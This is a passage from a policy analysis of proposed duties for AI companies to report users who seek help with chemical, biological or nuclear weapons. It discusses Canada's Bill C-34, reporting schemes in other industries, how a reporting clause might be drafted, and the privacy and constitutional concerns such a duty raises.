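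Article 18 is therefore better read as applying to saved conversations. It is harder to apply to temporary chats, which the user has asked the company not to keep, and to businesses that run a model through their own software and store the conversations themselves. Until a court or the Commission settles the matter, a developer would have a respectable legal argument for not reporting case B.

### Canada's choice after Tumbler Ridge

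Soon after the shooting, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, supported a single national threshold at which AI companies would have to report people who plot or threaten violence (Lethbridge Herald, 2026). *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026), a memo from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, called for immediate regulation of chatbots but warned against making police reporting the first step.

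*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, gives the fullest argument against a duty to report. It points out that the police already knew about the attacker's mental-health crises and the guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the chats. A company with so little context would report anything ambiguous to protect itself, and the police would have to work out what it meant. That extra work is a real drawback, but the police, who alone could have connected the chats with the guns, never saw the chats.

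The government introduced its bill on 10 June 2026. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would regulate social media and chatbots through a new Digital Safety Commission. It does not make chatbot companies report anyone to the police. It would require them to do three other things that bear on weapons attempts:

- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately break off and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.
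- The company must disclose its criteria, "if any", for telling the police about a user who may kill or seriously injure someone.
- It must also give the regulator the number of times it notified the police, which agencies it notified and in what circumstances. The published version leaves out the circumstances.

A later review must recommend whether to create a duty to notify the police. The review must begin within three years of the relevant section coming into force, and the minister must give Parliament the report within a year of finishing the review. If the section came into force in mid-2027, Parliament might not see the recommendation until 2031.

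Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had argued for this approach in March, and he welcomed the bill because it makes companies explain their reporting policies without requiring them to pass private conversations to the police (Geist, 2026). The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, an advocacy group, expects companies to read the same disclosure rule as encouragement to send sensitive chats to the police, who would otherwise need a judge's permission to see them (*Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*). The group may be right that a company would rather publish a high number than explain a low one after an attack, but the published counts would at least show whether that was happening.

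The Government of British Columbia (2026) objected that Bill C-34 fell short of its request for a clear national reporting threshold, and worried about how long the rest would take.

In case A, the bill would require nothing, because the user has not expressed an intention to hurt anyone. In case B, if the user said what the toxin was for, the chatbot would have to stop and suggest a crisis line, but the company could still decide not to tell the police. Breaking off the chat might calm somebody in distress, but it would also warn a careful poisoner that the company had noticed. If the user bought materials without ever stating a purpose, the duty to interrupt might not apply.

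The bill would require social media companies that take down terrorist content, or content that incites violence, to preserve it and the related data for a year. Its division on chatbots has no matching rule, although the police would want the records of case B just as much.

DLA Piper (2026) puts the penalties at up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, with criminal fines of up to C$20 million or 5% for the worst offences. But the penalties would enforce disclosure, so a company that published a policy of never calling the police would have complied on that point.

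Pressure for more has grown since June. In September, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge attacker. If that is correct, the model did more than receive worrying messages, and a law triggered by harm might also cover the case. *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that the province had asked Ottawa to change the criminal law to make AI accountable. Days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or a new bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

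C-34 is still in committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that one day of public testimony remained and that members would turn to amendments in the new year. The minister, Marc Miller, says he is open to changes, and the government has the majority to pass or reject any amendment. The committee has focused mostly on an age limit for social media and the definition of hate speech.

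### Four older duties

None of these laws has produced much evidence yet on how well suspicion works as a trigger for reporting, but older schemes in other industries have. Three of the four schemes in the table are legal duties. The fourth, reporting by American companies that synthesize DNA to order, has been based on voluntary guidance.

| | US banks | US online services | EU chemical sellers | US DNA synthesis companies |
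|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Suspicious transactions | Child sexual abuse material | Suspicious purchases of explosives precursors | Suspicious orders |
| Trigger | Bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that $5,000 or more involves crime or has no lawful purpose | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the buyer wants to make explosives illegally | Dangerous sequence, and the company cannot confirm that the customer is legitimate |
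| Deadline | 30 days, or 60 if there is no suspect | As soon as reasonably possible | 24 hours | None |
| Recipient | FinCEN, part of the US Treasury | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | National contact point | FBI |
| Penalty | Fines, and prison for wilful violations | Up to $1 million for a repeated wilful failure | Each country decides | None for failing to report |
| Immunity for the reporter | Yes, from civil claims | Yes, except for malice, recklessness or intentional misconduct | None in the EU regulation | No special immunity |
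| Yearly volume | 4.6 million (fiscal year 2023) | 20.5 million (2024) | No regular EU-wide total | No official count |

American banks must also keep their reports secret from the customer, because a customer who learned of a report could move the money. Similarly, the user in case B could hide the materials after an abrupt message about a crisis line.

Section 2258A of the US criminal code requires companies to report child abuse material they actually know about, but not to search for it. Van Dort proposes this law as a model for a duty to report serious online threats. Its structure is attractive because it has one national recipient for reports and a clear trigger for reporting. But the trigger is clear because possessing an image of child abuse is normally a crime in itself, whereas asking a question about a toxin is not.

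EU Regulation 2019/1148, on chemicals that people can turn into explosives, deals more directly with judging intent. Under it, sellers should consider whether a buyer is vague about what the chemical is for, wants an odd quantity or combination, refuses to show identification, or insists on paying in an unusual way. These signs don't prove intent, but a shop assistant can recognise them without training in chemistry.

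The DNA companies compare each ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and if it matches, they look into the customer. US guidance from 2023 advises them to contact the FBI if they still can't establish that the order is legitimate. A 2024 framework made screening a condition for supplying federally funded researchers, so a company that ignored it could lose customers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise that framework.

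### How many reports do investigators use?

The figures for banks vary widely depending on what counts as "use". The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them about their activity in 2017. Those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up with the bank on 4% of the reports. If that rate held for all 640,000, investigators followed up on roughly one alert in 625. Similarly, Europol estimated in 2017 that authorities in the EU investigated only about 10% of such reports further.

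In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US federal government, found much wider use. It surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72% had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both results can be true, because an investigator who already has a suspect can search the database for old reports without calling the bank, so a report that nobody read when it arrived may still help years later.

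That is less reassuring for weapons. A stored report about case B might help convict the user after a poisoning, but it is mainly useful if somebody reads it the week it is filed.

In 2024 Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports of child abuse material from the American centre and judged 106,353 of them, or 52%, relevant under German criminal law. Irish police received 4,192 reports in 2020. They confirmed 852 as abuse material, about a fifth, and found 471 to be false positives, according to figures that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained. Differences between national laws partly explain these low shares, since an image that is illegal in the United States may be legal elsewhere.

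Even the Irish share is better than the one referral in seven that we get from the assumed numbers in section 2. That is discouraging for weapons reporting, because the companies reporting abuse images could match many of them to known files.

Irrelevant reports take up time that police need for relevant ones. For a 2024 study, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed police, platform staff and employees of the centre. Officers said they could not tell which reports to investigate first. Two reports might look alike when they arrived, even though one led to a person who was abusing a child and the other to someone who had shared a notorious video in disgust. Many companies left important parts of the form empty, often because they had assigned too few engineers to reporting. One estimate in the study was that 5% to 8% of reports led to an arrest.

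AI companies have already added to this problem. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the centre had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had scanned data it collected for training models. Amazon did not say where the material came from, so the police could do almost nothing with the reports. Amazon said it had deliberately set a low threshold and expected many false positives.

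The evidence on chemicals and DNA is thinner, because nobody regularly publishes how many reports sellers make or what happens to them. Some reports have led to convictions. In 2015, under an earlier version of the EU rule, staff at a German hardware store told the police about a couple who had bought an unusual amount of a listed chemical and given a false name. Police watched the couple, arrested them and found a pipe bomb in their home. A court convicted the man of weapons offences but could not establish that he had planned an attack. In Texas in 2011, a supplier reported a student's order to the FBI although no law required it to, and the student received a life sentence for trying to build a bomb.

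These successes show little about how often sellers miss a dangerous buyer. One experiment with DNA companies suggests they may miss many. With the FBI's approval, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 shipped them. A duty to report suspicious orders would have made no difference to those 36, because they had not noticed anything suspicious.

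### Why companies report too much

A simple calculation shows why a fine for missed reports leads to defensive reporting. Suppose that a company would pay $1 million if it failed to report a user who turned out to be dangerous, and that each report costs it $1,000 in staff time. The company saves money by reporting whenever

chance that the user is dangerous × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

that is, whenever the chance exceeds one in 1,000. In section 2's example, about one flagged user in 530 was a real danger before any human review. A company facing these costs would do better to send the police every flag and dismiss its reviewers.

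Immunity fairly protects honest reporters, but it makes this worse by also lowering the legal risk of a careless report. If an automated report cost only $100, the company would report once the chance reached one in 10,000.

The economist Előd Takáts described this problem for banks in a 2011 paper on "crying wolf". If fines for missed reports are too high, banks report so much that the authorities can no longer pick out the serious cases. He suggested charging banks a fee for each report. That might work for a bank with millions of transactions, but a government would struggle to justify charging a developer for warning it about a nerve agent.

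Companies do have reasons not to report. Users who fear being reported to the police may leave for a competitor, and a false report can cause a scandal. How much companies report depends on the size of the fine and on whether the regulator punishes a single misjudgement or only a reporting system that works badly.

### What has helped

In the Netherlands, banks report transactions that are merely "unusual" to a government unit. The unit decides which are suspicious and passes those on to the police. In 2022 it received about 1.9 million and passed on about 92,000, or one in twenty. It can make this judgment because it has access to police records and to reports from other banks. An office that received reports from every AI company would have a similar advantage, and might notice one person asking three chatbots for different parts of the same weapon recipe.

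Grouping related reports has also reduced the load. The American child protection centre received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, partly because it began letting companies bundle reports about the same viral event. The 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents, so bundling accounts for about 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop. Part of the remaining drop may be due to encrypted messaging, which would not be an improvement because it prevents companies from seeing the images.

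In 2024 Congress also extended the time companies must keep the material behind a report from 90 days to a year. Police with long backlogs had often got to a report after the company had deleted the material.

Since 2015, Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce has let police officers tell selected banks whom they are investigating, so the banks know what to look for. The National Crime Agency credits the taskforce with supporting more than 950 investigations and contributing to over 280 arrests. These are the agency's own figures, and nobody knows how many of the arrests would have happened anyway. Even so, banks plausibly write better reports when they know what the police need.

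### Which lessons carry over to weapons requests?

The biggest difference is in the evidence, because firms can't detect weapons requests by matching them against known files. DNA orders fall in between, because a customer can alter or split a sequence, but firms can still compare it with a reference list.

Even a perfect match does not reveal what a person intends. In 2021 Facebook examined 150 accounts that it had reported for sharing child abuse material and estimated that more than three quarters had shown no malicious intent. Many had shared the material out of outrage or as a bad joke. The reports were still valid because the images were illegal. But if three quarters of the users in a set of weapons reports had no malicious intent, most of those reports would be wrong.

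A chatbot company may also know less about its users than a bank, which has checked its customer's name, or a DNA company, which has a delivery address. It may have only an email address and some connection data. Police could take days to trace a user from these, and that delay matters more when the user is already buying materials.

The problem of too many reports applies less to AI companies than critics of a duty tend to assume. If a company reported all 50,000 flags from section 2's example in a year, that would be about 1% of the number of reports American banks file. With human review, it would send about 600. Few specialists can judge a biological threat, so 50,000 reports could still overwhelm them. But a duty that required some sign of intent, or real help from the model, would produce far fewer reports than child protection officers have to handle.

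The lessons about report quality apply here almost unchanged. A report that omits what the user asked, what the model answered and why the reviewer was worried would be as useless as Amazon's. Developers would need to keep the conversation long enough for police to use it. Police would need to tell developers which reports were useful, because reviewers would otherwise have no way to learn that they were reporting the wrong people.

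The chemical sellers' 24-hour deadline also suits case B better than the banks' 30 days, because police can still trace a laundered payment through records months later, when a toxin may be gone. But EU sellers have that duty only for explosives precursors. If the user in case B is buying unlisted ingredients for a toxin, the developer may be the only company with reason to call the police.

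## How could a duty to report attempts be worded?

According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a reporting duty needs at least a body that receives the reports, an event that triggers them, a time limit, and a consequence for companies that don't comply. Such duties are rare in the countries the paper covers. Of its 105 records on serious incident reporting, 78 confirm that no provision exists, and some of the other 27 describe only recommendations.

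A duty to report attempts would require a company to judge a person, so besides these four parts, the law would have to specify how sure the company must be, what it must disclose about the user, and what happens if it is wrong.

### Which companies?

The American state laws select companies by the computing power they used in training. Computing power is easy to measure, but a threshold based on it becomes outdated as training methods change. The Moran bill would instead let officials choose which companies must report. The Commerce Department would consult developers and other experts on the reporting thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Officials can react faster than Congress, but until they act no company knows whether the duty applies to it. The rival FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise its thresholds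 for computing power, revenue and spending, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Raising a threshold can release companies from the duty but can't extend it to a small company whose model turns out to be very good at biology.

For weapons attempts, it matters who can read the conversation. When someone uses a model through another company's app, the developer may see the messages but not the customer's name. The app's owner may have the name but employ nobody who understands toxins. Sidhu and colleagues observe more generally that signs of an incident are often spread across several companies, none of which sees them all. A drafter could therefore put the duty on any company that offers a capable model and can read what its users write. This would include many small businesses, so the law could let them comply by passing worrying cases to the developer.

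### What should trigger a report?

Loose wording can let companies withhold information, as two of Wei and Heim's examples show. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Car manufacturers exploited unclear rules on which safety documents they had to hand over. One denied that a defect existed and later recalled cars because of it.

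A very broad reporting trigger closes loopholes but creates too much work. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) expect reports of risks and incidents to exceed what supervisors can handle.

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes basing the duty to report on the company's own claims about its model. Before releasing a frontier model, the company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose a national security risk. The case would start with a broad claim, such as that the model creates no unacceptable biological risk. Narrower claims would support it, each backed by evidence such as an experiment in which novices do no better with the model than without it. After release, the company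 would have to report "any event which weakens a claim" in the case, even if nobody was harmed.

Nuclear power has similar rules. In 2024 a plant in Connecticut had to notify its regulator because a backup containment system had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown was coming. Ortega prefers this approach to the OECD's definition of a hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" harm. A response team with no relevant expert on call may be unable to judge whether harm is plausible, but it can check an event against a written claim.

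That comparison is easy if the claim is absolute. If a company has claimed that its model never gives useful help with nerve agents, a single working recipe from the model refutes it. Claims about rates are harder to check. Suppose a company says its safeguards let through one dangerous request in 1,000, a critic suspects the rate is one in 100, and exactly one of 1,000 dangerous requests succeeds. The chance of that result is about 37% if the company is right and about 0.04% if the critic is. The result therefore strongly favors the company's claim over the critic's. Even though someone now has a recipe for a weapon, the company's lawyers could argue that there was nothing to report.

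Ortega does not specify how strong the evidence against a claim must be. He also concedes that companies would have a reason to claim as little as possible. He suggests that an agency could review each case before release and insist on certain broad claims. That would probably work, but it would involve the government in every major release.

Other proposals name CBRN weapons directly. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out when an incident should go beyond national authorities. A summary of the framework, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, lists CBRN assistance among the few conditions that call for escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. A proposal quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require companies to report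 threats related to CBRN materials but leave the reporting of near misses voluntary. Both are simpler than Ortega's trigger, but "assistance" leaves out a determined user whom the model refused, and "threats" could cover anything from a joke to a finished weapon.

### How sure, and how soon?

If the law requires a report only when a company actually knows of a plot, few innocent users will be reported, but the company can wait until it is too late. Requiring a report on "reasonable grounds to suspect" produces earlier reports but more mistakes. A law could also cover what a company should have known, which would catch careless companies, but courts might judge them with hindsight. "Reasonable grounds to suspect" seems best for weapons, because a company often can't be certain of a plot until the police have searched somebody's home.

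The starting point of the reporting deadline can matter as much as its length. If the deadline runs from when a reviewer forms a suspicion, a company can gain time by reviewing slowly. Running it from when software flags the account removes that advantage. A large company could probably handle the earlier start, since the 50,000 flags a year in section 2's example would need only about four reviewers.

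Proposed deadlines vary widely:

- Ortega allows 24 hours from discovery.
- The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.
- *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests 24 hours for the most severe incidents and up to 15 days for the mildest.
- O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, point to American cybersecurity rules, which give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours and federal agencies just one.

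The shorter the deadline, the less a company will know when it reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a full report would get in the way of dealing with the incident, the company could send a simple notice and give the details afterwards or when officials request them. This suits weapons attempts because the police can start checking a name before the company has worked out how the user got round its safeguards.

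### Who should receive the reports?

Reporting directly to the police is quickest, but few officers can tell a dangerous question about toxins from a harmless one. A regulator can more easily get safeguards fixed, but it can also fine the company, which gives companies a reason to tell it as little as possible.

American aviation avoids this problem by having a body other than the regulator collect reports. Wei and Heim describe how pilots and other workers report safety problems to NASA, which removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally can't use them for enforcement. The scheme has received over two million reports since 1975. But when the railways set up a similar scheme, only 23 of 800 companies took part, and Wei and Heim think AI developers might be just as reluctant.

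CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared. It recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. NASA's model also has a more basic problem when applied to weapons, because it removes names from reports and police could not use them to identify a poisoner.

O'Brien and colleagues propose a coordinator, a US government office that would receive findings about dangerous capabilities, sort them and forward each to an agency able to respond, such as the health department for a biological risk. They expect 100 to 1,000 reports a year and estimate that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million. That is expensive, at about $8,000 to $80,000 per report, but it pays for specialist judgement.

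The same office could take reports about users. The roughly 600 referrals in section 2's example would fit within its expected volume. Night cover would be a strain, because staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, or a third of the office.

Where to put the office is less obvious. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, say that a government recipient needs tight security, technical skill, the authority to act, and independence. No agency on O'Brien and colleagues' list is clearly strong in all four. The government's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, understood models but was not a regulator. The cybersecurity agency CISA already ran a system for sharing threat information, and the Energy Department had classified laboratories.

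Kolt and colleagues accept that different bodies might receive different kinds of report, but dividing reports among too many bodies can cause confusion. Wei and Heim count at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cyber incidents across 22 federal agencies. A single office that forwards cases to specialists would avoid this problem.

### What happens after a report?

The police need to know who the user is, but they may not need the whole conversation at once. Ortega's basic form covers the events, their effects and the company's response. In his example of a phishing attack on the electricity grid, the company also reports what it knows about the attacker's identity and plans, six hours after discovering the attack. O'Brien and colleagues want the coordinator to collect only what it needs to sort reports. A law could combine these ideas by requiring the company to send a short notice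 identifying the user and to preserve the rest for investigators.

An agency's follow-up powers determine whether a report leads to repairs. The agency Ortega describes could obtain the full record of the attacker's use, test the model itself, and order changes at every relevant company. In his example, it finds a new jailbreak and makes developers test their models against it before release. This could stop the next person who tries the jailbreak at any of several companies, but the agency would need engineers good enough to find the flaw, and Ortega leaves open whether it would have them. Arnold and Llerena also want investigative powers, because officials often can't say which details they need until after a serious event.

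Penalties may make companies more careful, but protection from lawsuits may make them more willing to report. Wei and Heim cite a study finding that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average where companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the companies became more careful. They also note that companies afraid of being sued may deliberately keep fewer records. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

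Immunity could protect a company from claims by users it wrongly reported, lawsuits by victims who use the report as evidence, or penalties for the failed safeguard. Protection from users' claims has the fewest drawbacks, though a wrongly reported user would have nobody to sue unless the company acted in bad faith. In victims' lawsuits, courts could exclude the report but still let victims obtain the original conversation. Protection from penalties would let a company that gave out a recipe for a toxin escape punishment by promptly admitting it. The White House's advice on easing liability, which agencies can ignore, guarantees none of these protections.

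### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration that combines several of these options. No legislature has considered it.

1. A company that offers an AI model able to give substantial help with a CBRN weapon, and that can read users' requests, must notify the national reporting office if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a user (a) intends to make, obtain or use such a weapon and (b) has taken a step towards doing so.
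2. A step includes getting substantial help from a model, seeking materials or equipment, carrying out a test, or choosing a target. Asking a question is not enough.
3. The company must send the notice within 24 hours of forming the suspicion, and within 72 hours of its systems flagging the conduct that gave rise to it. The notice must state the grounds for suspicion and any details the company already holds about the user's identity. The company must preserve the relevant conversations for a year.
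4. Every three months, the company must report how many other accounts it found seeking help with CBRN weapons, by type of weapon, whether the model helped, and what the company did. These totals must not identify anyone. The company must also describe how it looks for such accounts.
5. The office may require the company to explain its totals, and may test its detection with accounts of the office's own.
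6. A user cannot sue a company over a notice sent in good faith. The office may fine a company that knowingly withholds a notice or whose reporting system regularly fails, but not one that makes a single reasonable misjudgement.

Requiring both intent and a step would cut the number of false referrals. In section 2's example, human review left about 86 dangerous users and 500 harmless ones. If, for illustration, 80% of the dangerous users had taken a recognisable step and only 5% of the harmless ones appeared to have done so, the company would refer about 68 dangerous users and 25 harmless ones. Nearly three in four referrals would be correct, compared with one in seven before. However, about 17 dangerous users whom reviewers had already suspected would appear only in the totals.

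The totals would need a common way of counting. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a repeated failure is one incident or many, and the same problem arises when one person sends fifty messages about a toxin. Under paragraph 4, companies would count accounts because that is fairly easy, although a person with ten accounts would be counted ten times.

Companies must report the totals because voluntary figures would be hard to compare from one company to another. The totals are anonymous, so a company can report a refused request without identifying the person who made it.

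### The test cases under both triggers

| | Illustrative clause | Ortega's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: the model refuses to help with a toxin | Counted in the quarterly totals | No report |
| Case B: the model helps and the user seems to be buying materials | Notice identifying the user within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours if the help weakens a claim |
| Case C: an attack injures people after a model helped | Notice within 24 hours, if the company has not already sent one | Report within 24 hours if the help weakens a claim |

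In case A, the refusal supports the company's claim that its safeguards work, so Ortega's trigger would not require a report. Under the illustrative clause, the government would at least learn that people were making such requests. If requests about one toxin rose tenfold in a quarter, the government might warn the companies that sell the ingredients.

In case B, Ortega's trigger could require a report sooner than the illustrative clause. The company would have to report once it discovered that its model had given useful help, while the clause also requires a sign of intent, which might appear only with the purchases. But Ortega's trigger depends on what exactly the company had claimed about its model. If it had claimed only that the model could not help novices, and the user was a trained chemist, the claim would still hold and no report would be due, even though a chemist making those purchases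 is more dangerous than a novice.

Case C shows the same difference. If the model only repeated what was in library books, it arguably gave no meaningful help, and a claim that it gave none would stand. The illustrative clause would still cover the attacker, because using a weapon proves both intent and steps towards carrying it out. A notice after the attack might help the police find accomplices.

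The result is reversed for the poison questions put to ChatGPT in 2025. Some users got "deadly accurate" answers but, as far as anyone has reported, showed no intent to hurt people. Ortega's trigger would have required a report within 24 hours of discovery if OpenAI had claimed that its model could not give such help. Under the illustrative clause, those users would have appeared only in statistics, up to three months later. That is a serious weakness, because someone who did intend harm could use the same flaw in the meantime.

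A legislature could adopt both duties, requiring a report to the police about the user and a report to the regulator about the model, without names. The second duty could also cover near misses. Wei and Heim find a consensus that authorities should not punish anyone for reporting their own near misses, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests giving companies regulatory credit for doing so.

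### Companies that do not look

If a duty to report begins only when a company suspects an attempt, companies have a reason not to look for attempts. Suppose one company spends $5 million a year on finding weapons requests and sends 600 notices, while its competitor spends nothing and sends none. Only the first company risks a fine for withholding a notice, because its competitor never finds anything to report. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with safety testing. If a company only has to report what it finds in a risk assessment, and no law sets minimum requirements for the assessment, it has a reason to do a poor one or none at all.

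The direct solution is to require monitoring. Ortega leaves open how actively companies should search users' conversations. In the United States, constitutional limits may restrict compelled monitoring (section 7). A softer option is to give the immunity in paragraph 6 only to companies that meet a published standard of monitoring. Companies could still choose to monitor less, at greater legal risk. But even this option would encourage them to read more of what innocent people write.

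Paragraphs 4 and 5 would instead expose poor monitoring. If two companies had the same number of users and one found 4,000 weapons requests in a quarter while the other found 12, the office would know to question the second company first. It could then test both with accounts that imitate dangerous users, much as the MIT researchers tested DNA companies. If a company caught 60 of 100 test accounts, its true catch rate for requests of that kind would probably lie between 50% and 70%. Real attackers may behave differently from officials imitating them, so a good result would not prove much, though a company would struggle to explain a very bad one.

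Companies also learn of problems from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. If a user's flatmate warns a chatbot company about suspicious jars in the kitchen, the company may have reasonable grounds for suspicion even though its software flagged nothing. The law should explicitly cover such warnings, or some companies will stop reading them to avoid having to report.

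### Open-weight models and users who switch services

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Someone who runs it on their own computer sends the developer nothing, so the developer can't report what it is used for. Paragraph 1 would exempt the developer for that reason. Ortega does not settle how his scheme would apply to such models, but suggests that whoever hosts the model might do the reporting. This could work when a cloud company offers the model as a service and can read the requests, but not when someone runs the model on their own laptop, because no company would see the requests.

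That exemption could encourage a company that wants to avoid the duty to release its model's weights. But the developer can still test the model before release, and a law could require it to report dangerous capabilities even if it will never see who uses the model. O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator would be most useful here. It could give health agencies and DNA companies some time to prepare, though it would not find a person misusing the model in private. O'Brien and colleagues also note that capabilities found only in the most advanced models today may later appear in weaker ones, so a report about a closed model can serve as an early warning about open ones.

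Users who switch services are a different problem, because each company sees only their conversations with its own service. If one chatbot refuses a request, the user can try another, or split a plan among several so that each request looks innocent. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, described in section 1, doesn't obviously cover the names of suspicious users.

Kolt and colleagues propose sharing safety information only with developers that contribute some. That gives developers a reason to take part, but those that refuse would receive no warnings, and a dangerous user might well prefer their services. If companies shared users' names directly with each other, they would also create a blacklist. A novelist whom one company misjudged could lose access to every chatbot without learning why.

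The national office could look for matches instead. Companies would turn the email addresses and phone numbers of suspicious accounts into codes, using a secret key that prevents outsiders from guessing the originals. The office would see only that the same code had arrived from two or three companies, and could then ask those companies to review the accounts together. Gomez and colleagues' framework has a similar step for deciding whether to assess an incident alone or as part of a pattern.

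Matching would miss careful attackers, who will use a new address and phone number each time. It would also weaken the anonymity of the second tier, because the office would hold a code for each suspicious person as well as a total. But without matching, a user whom three companies refused in the same week would add three to the quarterly totals, and nobody would know it was the same person.

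## Does compulsory reporting violate users' privacy?

An office that matched suspicious accounts across companies would find more dangerous users, but it would also hold records on many people who had done nothing wrong. Privacy advocates object to keeping such records and to reading private conversations to create them. Their objection is strongest against a law that makes companies search every chat or give the police the name of anyone who asks about a toxin. It is much weaker in case B, where the model has already helped and the user seems to be buying materials.

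### What users could lose

People tell chatbots things they would hide from a friend. EFF (2025), an American digital-rights group, gives the examples of asking how to get abortion pills or escape an abusive relationship, and compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary. Users usually type only a few words into a search engine, but they may tell a chatbot the whole story, including a husband's name and the date they plan to leave him.

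Critics fear that a reporting duty would make AI companies inform on their users. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Geist compares chats to email, saying that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their messages and report on them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues that companies would have to surveil and disclose private conversations on a scale that is hard to reconcile with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that the proposals threaten freedom of expression.

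Most of the people reported might be innocent, as in section 2's example, and a wrong report can bring officers to someone's door.

The best-known wrongful report of this kind began in 2021, when a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police got a warrant for his searches, messages, location history and stored files, and concluded that he had committed no crime. The New York Times reported in 2022 that he learned of the investigation when the police wrote to him in December 2021, and that Google still refused to restore his account. No similar case of an AI company wrongly reporting someone over weapons seems to be public, but people who are wrongly reported might not know it.

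The other fear is that researchers, novelists and patients will stop asking lawful questions. EFF predicts this effect but does not measure it. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes users' anger when OpenAI disclosed its policy, but angry users may still ask much the same questions.

Evidence from outside AI suggests that the fear is reasonable. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which were legal to read, fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison, after news of American mass surveillance broke in June 2013. Therapy is a closer parallel, because many American states require therapists to warn or protect people whom a patient threatens. The economist Griffin Edwards compared states in a 2014 paper and estimated that mandatory duties to warn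 raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients stopped confiding or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is one study of a rare crime, so the figure may well be wrong. But a reporting duty could lead to deaths, as well as reduce privacy, if it stops someone with violent thoughts from talking to the only listener who might have calmed them down.

The main reply is that companies already read flagged chats and refer some users to the police, under criteria they can change at will. A law would reduce privacy further only where it made them read or report more than they do now. A narrow, public threshold might even reassure a novelist who now has to guess what OpenAI means by "imminent". The comparison with email is also limited, because Google carries an email between two people, whereas a chatbot company's own product writes the answer. A company whose model has explained how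 to make a toxin therefore has more responsibility for what happens next than an email provider does.

### When does an American company search for the state?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant, based on probable cause, before it searches somebody's private papers. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in records they had handed to a bank. Under this "third-party doctrine", users might lose protection for their chats by sharing them with an AI company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) reported in May that federal courts apparently had not yet decided whether the doctrine applies to chatbot conversations.

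The Supreme Court has since made protection more likely. On 29 June 2026 it ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie* that police conducted a search when they got about two hours of a man's location data from Google, even though he had switched the tracking on. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the ruling casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information. A long conversation with a chatbot usually reveals more than two hours of someone's movements, so it would be odd to protect it less. Earlier in 2026, a federal court in New York cited Anthropic's privacy policy in finding that a defendant named Heppner could not reasonably expect his chats with Claude to stay private. But Woods Rogers' *Your AI Chatbot Just Became a Federal Witness* explains that the dispute was about attorney–client privilege, which has its own rules on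 confidentiality.

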